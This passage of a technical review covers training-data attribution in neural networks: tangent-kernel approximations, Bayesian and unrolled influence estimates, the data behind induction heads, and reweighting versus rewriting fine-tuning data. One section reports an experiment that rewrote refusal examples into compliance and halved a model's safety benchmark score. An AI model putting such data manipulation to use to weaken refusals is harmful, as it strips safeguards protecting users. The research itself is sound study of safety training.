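This is the formula for a random starting output, with the saved network in place of the initial one. It divides the change in the prediction after $t_0$ among the training examples. The effects of earlier training are contained in $f_{t_0}$ and the measured kernel, and the formula can't divide those among the examples.

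In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured approximations of the neural tangent kernel on trained classifiers and used them to explain those networks. The full kernel has an entry for every pair of examples and every pair of classes, so it is usually too large to store. Their main approximation adds up the gradient products for matching classes and rescales the result so that every input has a similarity of 1 with itself.

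With this kernel, they trained a simple surrogate model on the same training data. For each class, the surrogate's output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples plus a constant, so it divides into one contribution per example. To test the surrogate, they ranked inputs by the probability each model gave the correct class and compared the surrogate's ranking with the original network's. This is a stricter test than comparing accuracy, because two models can be equally accurate while making mistakes on different inputs. The two rankings correlated in all their experiments, including those on ResNet18, a standard image network, and BERT-base, an early language model.

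Engel and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that a kernel measured after training contains much of what a finished network has learned. The result is weaker evidence about influence. The surrogate learns its weights in a separate run after the network is trained, so they aren't the residuals accumulated during the original training. Its kernel also depends on all the training examples, including any whose removal one wants to study. Deleting an example from the surrogate leaves the kernel unchanged, whereas retraining the network without that example might change it.

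A kernel from the end of training can also misrepresent early training. In the example with blue and grey skies, the grey-sky plane helps the test photograph under the final kernel, although the plane at first pushed the output the other way. Tsai and colleagues found that the final kernel works better than the initial one for planes and cars, but they tested only finished networks.

Fine-tuning may be a better setting for the restarted formula, because the network has already learned useful features and its parameters often move only a short distance. Simon and colleagues write that recent evidence suggests language models stay close to their linear approximation during fine-tuning, citing Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025). Sun and Valaee also suggest that their method might apply to fine-tuned models, though they didn't test it on one.

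If the approximation holds, a kernel measured just before fine-tuning could show which fine-tuning examples move a prediction at each step. Language models usually train with cross-entropy and an optimiser such as Adam, so the calculation would need a numerical solver and a kernel adjusted for the optimiser. The calculation would not score the pretraining examples, whose influence is already part of the starting prediction and the kernel. To check the approximation, a researcher can measure the kernel again after fine-tuning, or train the linear approximation alongside the model as Sun and Valaee did.

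## Do methods without the fixed-kernel assumption also find that influence changes?

Researchers have also found that influence changes over time in networks whose kernels can change, including language models with up to 12 billion parameters. But they define influence in several ways, and a fixed kernel could produce some of the same changes.

### Influence as a covariance of losses

The stagewise study by Lee and colleagues, which predicted reversals such as the one between "dog" and "poodle", measures influence with the Bayesian influence function. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, adapted this function to single checkpoints of a neural network. It replaces the one trained network with a probability distribution over parameters, in which a lower training loss makes parameters more likely:

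$$p(\theta)\propto p_0(\theta)\,\exp\Bigl(-\sum_j w_j\,\ell_j(\theta)\Bigr).$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of example $j$ in the loss, normally 1, and $p_0$ is a starting distribution. The influence of example $i$ on a test input $x$ is the derivative of the expected test loss with respect to $w_i$. Differentiating the exponential gives $-\mathbb E[\ell_i\ell_x]$, and differentiating the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 gives $+\mathbb E[\ell_i]\,\mathbb E[\ell_x]$. Together,

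$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[\ell_x]}{\partial w_i}=-\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_x).$$

Giving an example more weight therefore lowers the test loss if parameters that fit the example well also tend to fit the test input well. The formula doesn't require inverting a Hessian, and the checkpoint doesn't have to be a minimum.

To measure influence at a checkpoint $\theta_t$, Kreer and colleagues choose a $p_0$ proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_t\rVert^2)$, which keeps the parameters near the checkpoint. They start at $\theta_t$, run gradient descent with added random noise, record the losses at each step, and compute the covariances. To leading order, the result equals the Hessian-based influence function with a damping term $\gamma$. They warn that the sampling can be biased for neural networks. They also have no rigorous way to choose $\gamma$, although it is part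 of the definition of the influence.

In the fixed-kernel regime with half the squared error, the sampled parameters follow a normal distribution, so the covariance has an exact value:

$$-\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_x)=-r_i\,r_x\,c_i(x)-\tfrac12\,c_i(x)^2,\qquad c_i(x)=\bigl[k(x)^{\top}(K+\gamma I)^{-1}\bigr]_i .$$

The residuals $r_i$ and $r_x$ are those at the centre of the distribution, and $c_i(x)$ is the label coefficient from the removal formula, with $\gamma$ in place of $\lambda$. Only the residuals differ between checkpoints, so the Bayesian influence function changes during training, and can change sign, even with a fixed kernel.

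Like the Hessian-based formula, it doesn't undo what the example contributed before the checkpoint.

### Why influence might peak or change sign

Lee and colleagues base their predictions on singular learning theory, which studies models where many different parameters give the same predictions. According to this theory, the distribution can move abruptly from one region of parameter space to another as the amount of data grows. During such a transition, both regions, or phases, have substantial probability. If the phases have probabilities $\pi$ and $1-\pi$, the covariance is the average covariance within the phases plus

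$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(m_i-m_i')\,(m_x-m_x'),$$

where $m_i$ and $m_i'$ are the mean losses on example $i$ in the two phases, and likewise for $x$.

Suppose the new phase's loss is 0.6 lower on "dog" and 0.5 lower on "sparrow". The extra term is 0.027 when the new phase's probability is 10%, rises to 0.075 at 50%, and then falls, so influence peaks in the middle of the transition. If the new phase is better for one example and worse for the other, the extra term is negative and can reverse the sign of the total.

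The theory describes a distribution that changes as data accumulate, whereas gradient descent follows a single path. Lee and colleagues call this their main theoretical gap. A large $\gamma$ also keeps the samples near one checkpoint, a region that may not include both phases. Evidence for the predictions therefore has to come from experiments.

### Dogs, sparrows and pines

Their first experiment used a network small enough to analyse exactly. It had two layers, 50 hidden neurons and no activation function, and it learned to list the features of eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The 15 features form a hierarchy in which all the objects are living things, some are animals, and some of the animals are mammals. Each input is a list of eight numbers, with a 1 in the object's own position and zeros elsewhere, so it contains no information about the hierarchy.

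The network learned broad distinctions before finer ones, and the influence of "dog" changed as it did so. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, "dog" helped it learn "sparrow" and hindered it in learning "pine". Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, "dog" hindered it in learning "sparrow". Influence peaked when the hidden representations of the objects separated.

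To check these results, Lee and colleagues retrained the network without "dog" and measured the removal effect on the loss for the other objects at every time $t$. The effect rose, fell and changed sign in a similar pattern. The Bayesian curve in the main comparison is not fully independent of retraining, because they plotted the sampling settings that agreed best with it. But the pattern also appeared in a curve derived from the network's equations and in the damped Hessian-based function.

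They also removed "dog" for only 100 epochs, starting at different points in training, and added up the change in loss over those epochs. Removing it at around epoch 3,000 harmed "cat" the most, and removing it at around epoch 6,000 helped "cat" the most. The critical period for "sparrow" came earlier. Because this test includes only the change in loss during the removal, it comes close to measuring instantaneous influence, but it doesn't show whether a short removal affects the finished network.

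### What a fixed kernel would do with the same objects

A fixed kernel can make "dog" first help and then hinder "sparrow", provided the two inputs are similar to begin with. Take just these two objects, and let each have a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other. They share two features, with labels of $+1$ for both, and differ in one, with labels of $+1$ and $-1$. The residuals on the shared features decay as $e^{-1.5t}$ and those on the other feature as $e^{-0.5t}$. The updates for "dog" therefore lower the loss on "sparrow" at the rate

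$$0.5\,\bigl(2e^{-3t}-e^{-t}\bigr).$$

This rate starts at 0.5 and reaches zero at $t=0.35$. It is most harmful at $t=0.90$, when it is $-0.14$, and then moves back toward zero. Neither a sign change nor a peak is enough to show that the kernel has changed.

In the experiment, however, the inner product of any two different inputs is zero, so the infinite-width kernel between them is also zero. With that kernel fixed, removing "dog" would have no effect on any other object at any time. In the actual network, the kernel value between two different objects is the inner product of their hidden representations. It starts close to zero and grows as the network learns to represent animals alike. All the influence of one object on another depends on this change in the kernel.

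The residuals still affect the influence between examples. When the network has learned what animals share but not how mammals differ from birds, the representations of "dog" and "sparrow" are similar, but their remaining errors point in opposite directions. The residuals therefore account for the influence's change of sign, much as in the fixed-kernel example, although the changing kernel makes the influence possible.

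The timing also differs. In the two-layer linear network, the strength $g$ of a pattern with final strength $s$ follows

$$g(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st}-1+s/g(0)},$$

in suitable units of time. If $s=1$ and $g(0)$ is one millionth, the network takes 5.8 units of time to learn the first 10% of the pattern, but only another 2.2 to reach 90%. An eigenmode in the fixed-kernel regime learns fastest at the very start and reaches 10% in less than a twentieth of the time it needs for 90%. The long wait followed by a rapid rise produces distinct stages, which a fixed kernel does not produce from a zero starting output.

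### Brackets and repeated text

Lee and colleagues then studied Pythia-14M, the smallest model they used from Pythia, a family of public language models with many saved checkpoints. They sorted tokens (words or pieces of words) into classes such as opening brackets, closing brackets and word endings, and calculated the average influence between classes. Very early in training, opening brackets helped the model predict closing brackets and vice versa, but this effect soon reversed as the model learned to distinguish them.

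Another class contained induction patterns, in which a token follows the same token as it did earlier in the text. For instance, after "Harry Potter" has appeared once, a second "Harry" makes "Potter" easy to predict. The influence between such tokens began to strengthen after about 128 steps and seemed to peak about 30,000 steps later.

To look more closely, they trained their own copy of the model and saved it every 100 steps. They tested it on sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first, and no two sequences shared any tokens. The influence between the second halves of different sequences rose sharply just after the model began to form induction heads, the parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came next. The influence between the first halves stayed low.

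A fixed kernel probably couldn't reproduce this rise. The language-model scores are correlations between losses, not covariances. With a fixed kernel and squared error, such a correlation can't be larger in magnitude than the correlation between the two sampled outputs, which is the same at every checkpoint. While the residuals are large compared with the spread of the samples, the score is already close to this limit, so it could fall or change sign later but would not start near zero and then climb steeply. This argument doesn't prove the point for language models, because they train with cross-entropy rather than squared error.

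The strongest causal evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained a transformer with three million parameters for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during one 500-step window. Induction heads formed at about step 7,000 without the extra weight, and as early as step 5,000 when the window started at step 4,000 or 5,000. The earliest windows delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming, and a window starting at step 2,000 made little difference to the timing.

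In the fixed-kernel regime, extra weight in an early window doesn't change the speeds of the eigenmodes afterwards, so it can't permanently stop a model from learning a pattern. The harmful effect of early weighting is therefore good evidence of feature learning. But each window had only one run, and all the runs shared their initial weights and data order, so the exact boundaries between helpful and harmful windows may differ in other runs.

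### Following the actual training steps

The Bayesian influence function looks at one checkpoint at a time. Unrolled differentiation instead follows the updates that produced the model. Wang and colleagues use it to estimate a trajectory-specific removal effect: the change in the final test loss if one example were missing from the batch at step $s$, while the initial weights, the other examples and their order stayed the same. To first order, the change after $T$ steps is

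$$\eta_s\,\nabla\ell_x(\theta_T)^{\top}\Bigl[\prod_{q=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_q H_q)\Bigr]\nabla\ell_i(\theta_s),$$

where $H_q$ is the Hessian of the batch loss at step $q$. The two gradients have the same meaning as in the Hessian-based influence function. Each factor in the product between them describes how one later step changes the difference between the runs with and without the example.

With a fixed kernel, squared error and full-batch training, the product becomes a power of one matrix and the expression simplifies to

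$$\eta\,r_x(T)\,\bigl[k(x)^{\top}(I-\eta K)^{T-1-s}\bigr]_i\,r_i(s).$$

Apart from the test residual $r_x(T)$, this is one time step of the reweighting effect derived earlier.

Wang and colleagues find that an early example loses most of its influence when later examples resemble it. If a text on quantum computing comes up early and many similar texts follow, the model would have learned much the same without it. The plane photographs show the same effect with a fixed kernel. About 41% of an extra push from the dusk photograph at step 100 remains in the test prediction at step 5,000. Practically none of a push from a daylight photograph remains, because training on the other forty-nine has corrected for it.

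To make the calculation feasible, Wang and colleagues approximate the Hessians by products of training gradients and compress the gradients with random projections. They work backwards from the last training step and store one vector per training example. Computing an example's influence on any test input then takes a single inner product. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, computing these vectors was over 15 times as fast as the corresponding step of an efficient Hessian-based method.

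They checked the estimates on small networks and handwritten digits, using full gradients. For each of 100 random training examples, they retrained the network without that example, keeping the same initial weights and batch order. For a convolutional network trained for ten epochs, the estimated and actual effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.818 when the example was left out of only the last epoch, and 0.682 when it was left out of all ten. In the same test on a fully connected network, Hessian-based estimates had almost no correlation with the actual effects.

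The figure for complete removal is probably lower because the estimate adds up the effects of the separate epochs using residuals from the run that included the example. In the fixed-kernel regime, that sum gives the effect of reweighting the example, while the true effect of removing it depends on the leave-one-out residuals, which are larger.

The method can also estimate influence on intermediate checkpoints. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on Wikipedia articles for three epochs and tested it on an exact copy of a training text about a military video game. After the first epoch, the most influential training text was one about the history of war. After the second and third epochs, the video game text ranked first. A fixed kernel could produce a change like this, since later texts on similar subjects can reduce the effect of an early one.

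### Does early training leave a larger mark?

When Wang and colleagues trained the 410-million-parameter model on 1% of the Pile, a large public text collection, the average influence of text on the final model varied with when the text appeared in training. Influence was very high briefly at the start, then low for a long stretch, and rose gradually towards the end. They divided each score by the learning rate, so changes in step size don't directly explain the pattern.

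They attribute the high start to large early gradients and the low middle to saturation by later data. But in full-batch gradient flow, the two effects cancel exactly. If the weight of every example rises by 1% for a moment, the parameters move 1% faster along the same path. They end training slightly further along it, and how much further doesn't depend on when the speed-up happened. The average influence on the final model is therefore the same for every moment of training. This holds for any network or loss, whether or not the kernel changes.

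The measured pattern must come from something that gradient flow leaves out, such as random batches, weight decay or the optimiser, or from errors in the estimate. The optimiser is a particular concern because Wang and colleagues trained this model with AdamW, a variant of Adam, but their formula assumes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The final rise disappeared when they continued training an already trained GPT-2 on the Pile, so the pattern isn't universal.

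They did show that timing matters for choosing data. They selected training texts whose gradients resembled those of a validation batch, but only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000. Selecting only in those periods gave 96% of the improvement from selecting throughout, with less than a fifth of the extra computation. The result doesn't confirm the individual influence scores, because the selection didn't use them.

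### How accurate are the unrolled estimates?

Deng and colleagues tested how much the mismatch between optimisers matters. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides one by the square root of the other. Removing an example therefore changes the optimiser's memory as well as the parameters. Their corrected formula follows the change through all three quantities, at about three times the computational cost. They compared both formulas with retraining, removing each example from a single step:

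| Model trained with AdamW | Learning rate | Spearman, SGD formula | Spearman, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

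The formula has to match the optimiser that trained the model, so the AdamW formula isn't always better. On a small fully connected network trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the SGD formula reached 0.71 and the AdamW formula only 0.05.

Most of the remaining error comes from the first-order approximation. Each step adds some error, more at higher learning rates, and the errors accumulate until the end of training. Estimates were almost perfect for examples removed in the last few steps, at every learning rate tested, but less reliable for earlier examples. Deng and colleagues also derived a quantity that predicts, without retraining, which examples have large errors. It correlated with the actual errors at between 0.83 and 0.89.

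With plain gradient descent and a fixed kernel, this approximation gives the exact change in the prediction, because every later step acts linearly on the difference between the two runs. Its error in an SGD-trained network therefore partly reflects how far the network departs from a linear model. AdamW is a nonlinear optimiser, so with it the approximation would have some error even for a linear model.

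The same trade-off affects data selection. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's later effect but accumulates more error. For the fully connected network, the best look-ahead was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

*MathaMAGICal* (2026) computes the exact derivative through training, without approximating the Hessians. This derivative exists only if the training procedure is smooth enough. The running quantity in the calculation overflows over a full run, so the scores cover a shorter window of steps. They describe only that window and that run, and the ranking of the data may differ with another random seed. Even an exact derivative measures the effect of reweighting examples rather than removing them.

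### Which texts move a language model towards its final state?

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, avoid choosing a test input at all. They measure how much an update at step $s$ reduces the squared distance to the final parameters $\theta_T$:

$$\lVert\theta_T-\theta_s\rVert^2-\lVert\theta_T-\theta_{s+1}\rVert^2 .$$

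An update's contribution is positive if it brings the model closer to where it will end up, and negative if it takes the model further away. To divide this contribution among the examples in a batch, the method treats training as SGD and uses saved checkpoints instead of the parameters from every step.

They applied this to 18 training runs with 154 checkpoints each. Six were runs of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The other twelve came from PolyPythia, which repeats the training of the smaller models with different initial weights and data orders. For each interval between checkpoints, they drew 100 texts from each of 26 subject areas and looked at which subject areas the highest and lowest 5% of contributions came from.

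In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, science and computing texts made up a large share of the lowest contributors during the first half of training. Later, texts about books and literature became more common in that group, while science and computing texts became more common among the highest contributors. The share of texts with a negative contribution rose from 1% or less for most of the first 70,000 steps to between 8% and 10% near the end.

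The shift from literature to science and computing was not the same at every model size. Models with at least 410 million parameters showed a similar change among the lowest contributors, but in the models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, science and computing became more common among the lowest contributors towards the end of training. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models may go through the same phases more slowly. The highest contributors followed no single pattern across all six sizes.

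The shift also depends on measuring progress towards the final parameters. The ranking hardly changed when they used the parameters at step 140,000 as the destination instead of those at step 143,000 (Spearman correlation 0.997). The correlation fell to 0.57 with step 120,000 and to $-0.55$ with step 30,000, so a text that moves the model towards its state at step 30,000 may move it away from its final state. Scores similar to TracIn's, based on the loss on texts from one subject, didn't consistently show the shift.

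The early results are also the least certain. Nishida and colleagues retrained parts of the smallest model to compare their checkpoint approximation with the exact contributions under the SGD assumption. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.59 for steps 1,000 to 2,000, 0.81 for steps 10,000 to 11,000 and 0.95 for steps 100,000 to 101,000. All the models were trained with an adaptive optimiser, so the comparison doesn't test the SGD assumption itself.

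A fixed kernel could produce a shift of this kind. For a linear model with half the squared error, small steps and no regulariser, example $i$ reduces the squared distance to the final parameters at the rate

$$2\,r_i(t)\,\bigl(f_T(x_i)-f_t(x_i)\bigr).$$

If training continues until the model fits every label, this rate becomes $2r_i(t)^2$. All examples with labels of $\pm1$ then start with equal contributions, and those in slow eigenmodes later contribute the most. If science and computing texts lie mostly in slow modes, their contribution would grow relative to literature's without any change in the kernel. The rate can't be negative in this case, but it can be if training stops earlier, because an example's output may later move away from its label.

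The shift could therefore mean that Pythia's features changed in a way that made technical texts more useful, or just that the model took longer to fit them. It also doesn't show what the model gained from either kind of text because, as *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out, progress in parameter space alone doesn't prove that a model has acquired a particular ability. To find out whether technical text is more useful late in training, researchers would have to change the mixture of texts at different stages and compare the resulting models, which Nishida and colleagues did not do.

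## What can a changing ranking explain about a model?

Shares, removal effects and reweighting effects can rank the same training examples differently, and each suits a different question. The dusk photograph at step 5,000 has a value for each:

| Measure | What it explains | The dusk photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated share | How this training run built the prediction | Its updates supplied 0.081 of the output |
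| Removal effect | What the prediction depended on | Without it, the output would be 0.045 lower |
| Reweighting effect | What a small change in the data mix would do | Extra weight raises the output by 0.039 per unit |

Shares are a reasonable way to divide a payment among the photographers whose work was used in this training run. Someone who has to delete a photograph needs to know its removal effect, and someone adjusting how much the model trains on each kind of photograph needs to know the reweighting effects.

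*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* treats replacing a whole data mixture as a further case, and warns that an estimate made for one kind of change doesn't justify conclusions about another. Adding copies of the dusk photograph shows why. Based on the reweighting effect, a second copy should raise the output at step 5,000 by 0.039, and the actual rise is 0.035. For nine extra copies, the same estimate gives 0.35, but the actual rise is only 0.14.

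### Does only the final model need explaining?

A ranking made at the end of training can miss examples that mattered midway, such as the mislabelled one in the three-example case. The mislabelled images that dominated Zhang and Zhang's mid-training rankings would also be less prominent in a final ranking.

One could reply that only the final model matters, since nobody deploys the earlier ones. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that people who download a model without its training code or checkpoints can't determine what each example contributed during training, and should instead measure the final model's sensitivity to each example. They measure this by training the model further, both on all the data and with the example left out, and averaging the difference in results over random data orders.

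A good argument for this approach is that two models with identical parameters behave identically, whatever data produced them, so the training history adds nothing to a description of what the deployed model does. But sensitivity can be a poor guide to where that behaviour came from. Suppose the model in the invented example has trained to the end without a regulariser. All its residuals are zero, so further training changes nothing, with or without the dusk photograph. Its sensitivity to that photograph is therefore zero, although leaving the photograph out from the start would have lowered the output by 0.2.

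The two quantities also differ if training stops early. Suppose someone trains the model from step 5,000 for another 5,000 steps, once with the dusk photograph and once without it. The two outputs then differ by 0.034. If the photograph had been missing from the beginning, the difference at step 10,000 would have been 0.076.

A regulariser can remove this discrepancy. In the fixed-kernel regime, the regularised loss has only one minimum, so continuing to train without an example until convergence gives the exact effect of removing it, as measured at the end of training. However, the regulariser measures distance from the initial weights, which people who download a finished model usually don't have.

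Estimating sensitivity without continuing the training is difficult too. Wei and colleagues tested eight gradient-based methods on tables, images and text. Methods that only compare gradients were sometimes accurate at first but got worse as training continued. Influence functions were steadier, but never as accurate as the gradient-comparison methods at their best. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) likewise concludes that, in general, influence functions predict only the effect of fine-tuning on a slightly altered loss for a limited time.

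The final model is therefore enough to predict how it would respond to a little more training, but not to explain how it came to behave as it does. Even a complete training history is a limited guide to choosing data for the next stage. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* notes that examples that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it, while others may become useful only after the model has learned their prerequisites.

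### Where do a model's internal parts come from?

The fixed-kernel account links training data to outputs but leaves out the network's internal parts. It treats the network's features as fixed, so no new components form that could be traced back to the data. But language models form recognisable components during training, such as induction heads, which continue repeated patterns.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, trace such components to training texts. They start from the Hessian-based influence function and make two changes. In place of the test loss, they use a probe $g$ that measures how well one attention head does its job. For an induction head, the probe uses random sequences that repeat, and measures how strongly the head promotes the token that followed the same token last time. They also take all derivatives only with respect to the head's own parameters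 $\theta_h$. The score of training text $i$ is then

$$-\nabla_{\theta_h} g^{\top}\,H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h}\ell_i ,$$

where $H_h$ is an approximate Hessian for those parameters alone. A positive score predicts that more weight on the text would strengthen the head.

They applied this to four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. For each model, they scored all of the roughly 800,000 to 1.2 million texts from the period in which the induction head formed. They then retrained the models either with the gradients of the highest-scoring texts blocked, which has the same effect as deleting those texts, or with extra copies of them inserted. Each change involved 80,000 to 120,000 texts, about a tenth of those scored.

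Deleting the high-scoring texts delayed or weakened the induction heads, and adding copies made the heads form sooner. Deleting or adding the same number of random texts had little effect. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern for previous-token heads, which attend to the preceding token. As a stricter control for induction heads, they inserted texts that contained the same repeated two- and three-token sequences as the high-scoring texts. These had a weaker effect, so short repetitions alone did not explain the effect of the high-scoring texts.

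The selected texts mainly affected when the heads formed. Models trained with and without them eventually reached similar induction scores, and an induction head still developed when the researchers blocked 95% of the texts at random. Comparing the models only after training would therefore have shown little effect from texts that had mattered a lot earlier.

Many of the highest-scoring texts were very repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless characters. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in 2,000 of them and write programs to generate similar texts. Adding the generated texts raised the induction scores of all four models by 10% to 16%. The largest model's score rose by 9.8% with patterns found using the smallest model, but by only 2.6% with patterns found using the largest model itself.

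The retraining is good evidence that these texts speed up the formation of induction heads, at least in small models. For models with one billion and seven billion parameters, Chen and colleagues only inspected the top-ranked texts. Their scores also leave out indirect effects. If an induction head relies on a previous-token head, for example, the scores don't count the help it gets from a text that strengthens only the previous-token head.

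Their evidence about what induction heads do for the model is weaker. In-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, improved or worsened along with the induction heads in these experiments. They present this as direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. But they intervened on the data, not on the heads, and repetitive text could also teach other parts of the network to use context. They acknowledge that such hidden causes are possible.

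### Why can rewriting an example work when reweighting it doesn't?

People often treat a high influence score as a reason to delete an example or give it more weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether these changes alter a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned four open language models on 64,000 pairs of instructions and responses, and studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

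The researchers used Hessian-based influence functions to select the 1,600 examples predicted to strengthen abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to weaken it most. They deleted each group, doubled its weight, or kept its instructions and rewrote its responses to either decline to answer or agree to comply. After each change, they retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order.

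Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Neither larger changes in weight nor larger groups of examples produced a consistent pattern. Rewriting worked in both directions, and its effect generally grew with the number of rewritten examples. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the researchers replaced responses with refusals:

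| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Strengthening examples rewritten | Weakening examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The models also declined more questions they should have answered. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 71% or 68%, depending on which group was rewritten.

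The fixed-kernel formula suggests why rewriting can do so much more. The prediction is linear in the labels, so changing an example's label by $\Delta y$ changes the final prediction by exactly

$$c_i(x)\,\Delta y,$$

where $c_i(x)$ is the example's label coefficient. For the dusk photograph without a regulariser, this coefficient is 0.29. Changing its label from $+1$ to $-1$ lowers the final output by 0.57, while deleting the photograph lowers it by 0.20 and doubling its weight has no effect.

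This may also explain why rewriting worked at both ends of the ranking. With a regulariser, the Hessian-based score contains the product of the label coefficient and the residual. A new label changes the residual but not the coefficient, so an example with a strongly negative score can become strongly helpful. Similarly, when Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with the new responses, keeping the model fixed, the scores of the examples that had weakened abstention changed sign. Selecting examples by the absolute value of their scores was also among the most effective methods. The comparison is only suggestive, because language models don't train with squared error and their features can change.

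Some of the effect comes from the rewriting itself, whichever examples are chosen. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo2-7B. The original model scored 0.84 on HarmBench, a safety test. Rewriting the examples that most supported refusal so that they taught compliance lowered the score to 0.42, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.63. On harmful prompts from another test, WildJailbreak, the scores after rewriting were 0.33 and 0.35 respectively, so choosing examples by influence made almost no difference.

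Changing whole documents can also be too crude. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* describes a study by Coalson and colleagues (2025) of toxic text from a small language model. Dropping the 10% of training documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Penalising selected clusters of tokens, about 2% of the total, during pretraining reduced it by a factor of four to ten.

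### How should researchers report and check a ranking?

A ranking needs to be labeled with the measure, the time in training and the test quantity, because which example seems most important can depend on any of them, as the three-example case showed.

Luo and colleagues warn that raw influence scores from different checkpoints aren't directly comparable, because the gradients and the Hessian change during training. They instead compare two versions of an example at the same checkpoint, then track how the difference between them changes over training. The effect of removing an example on a prediction is easier to compare over time, because it is always a change in the same output.

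Researchers should also check the top-ranked examples by retraining, because the examples' content isn't enough to confirm a ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia and looked for the sentences that most influenced its knowledge of facts, such as which city is a country's capital. Only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both the city and the country, or the corresponding pair for other facts. Another 66% mentioned just one of the two. Such a sentence may have helped the model learn the fact, or it may only share a name with the test question.

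The obvious sources of a fact can also matter less than they appear to. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, the model's accuracy on facts well covered by Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

A check on a claim about influence should change the training data in the way the claim describes. If the claim is that a prediction depended on certain examples, the researcher should retrain from the start without them. If the claim concerns a small change in the data mix, the researcher should slightly adjust the examples' weights instead. Each run should use the same initial network weights and data order, and a control should make the same change to random examples. Retraining without some low-ranked examples can reveal influential ones that the method missed, and deleting similar examples together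 can reveal effects that don't appear when each is deleted alone. Recording the test quantity at several steps of each run also lets the researcher check the rankings from earlier in training.
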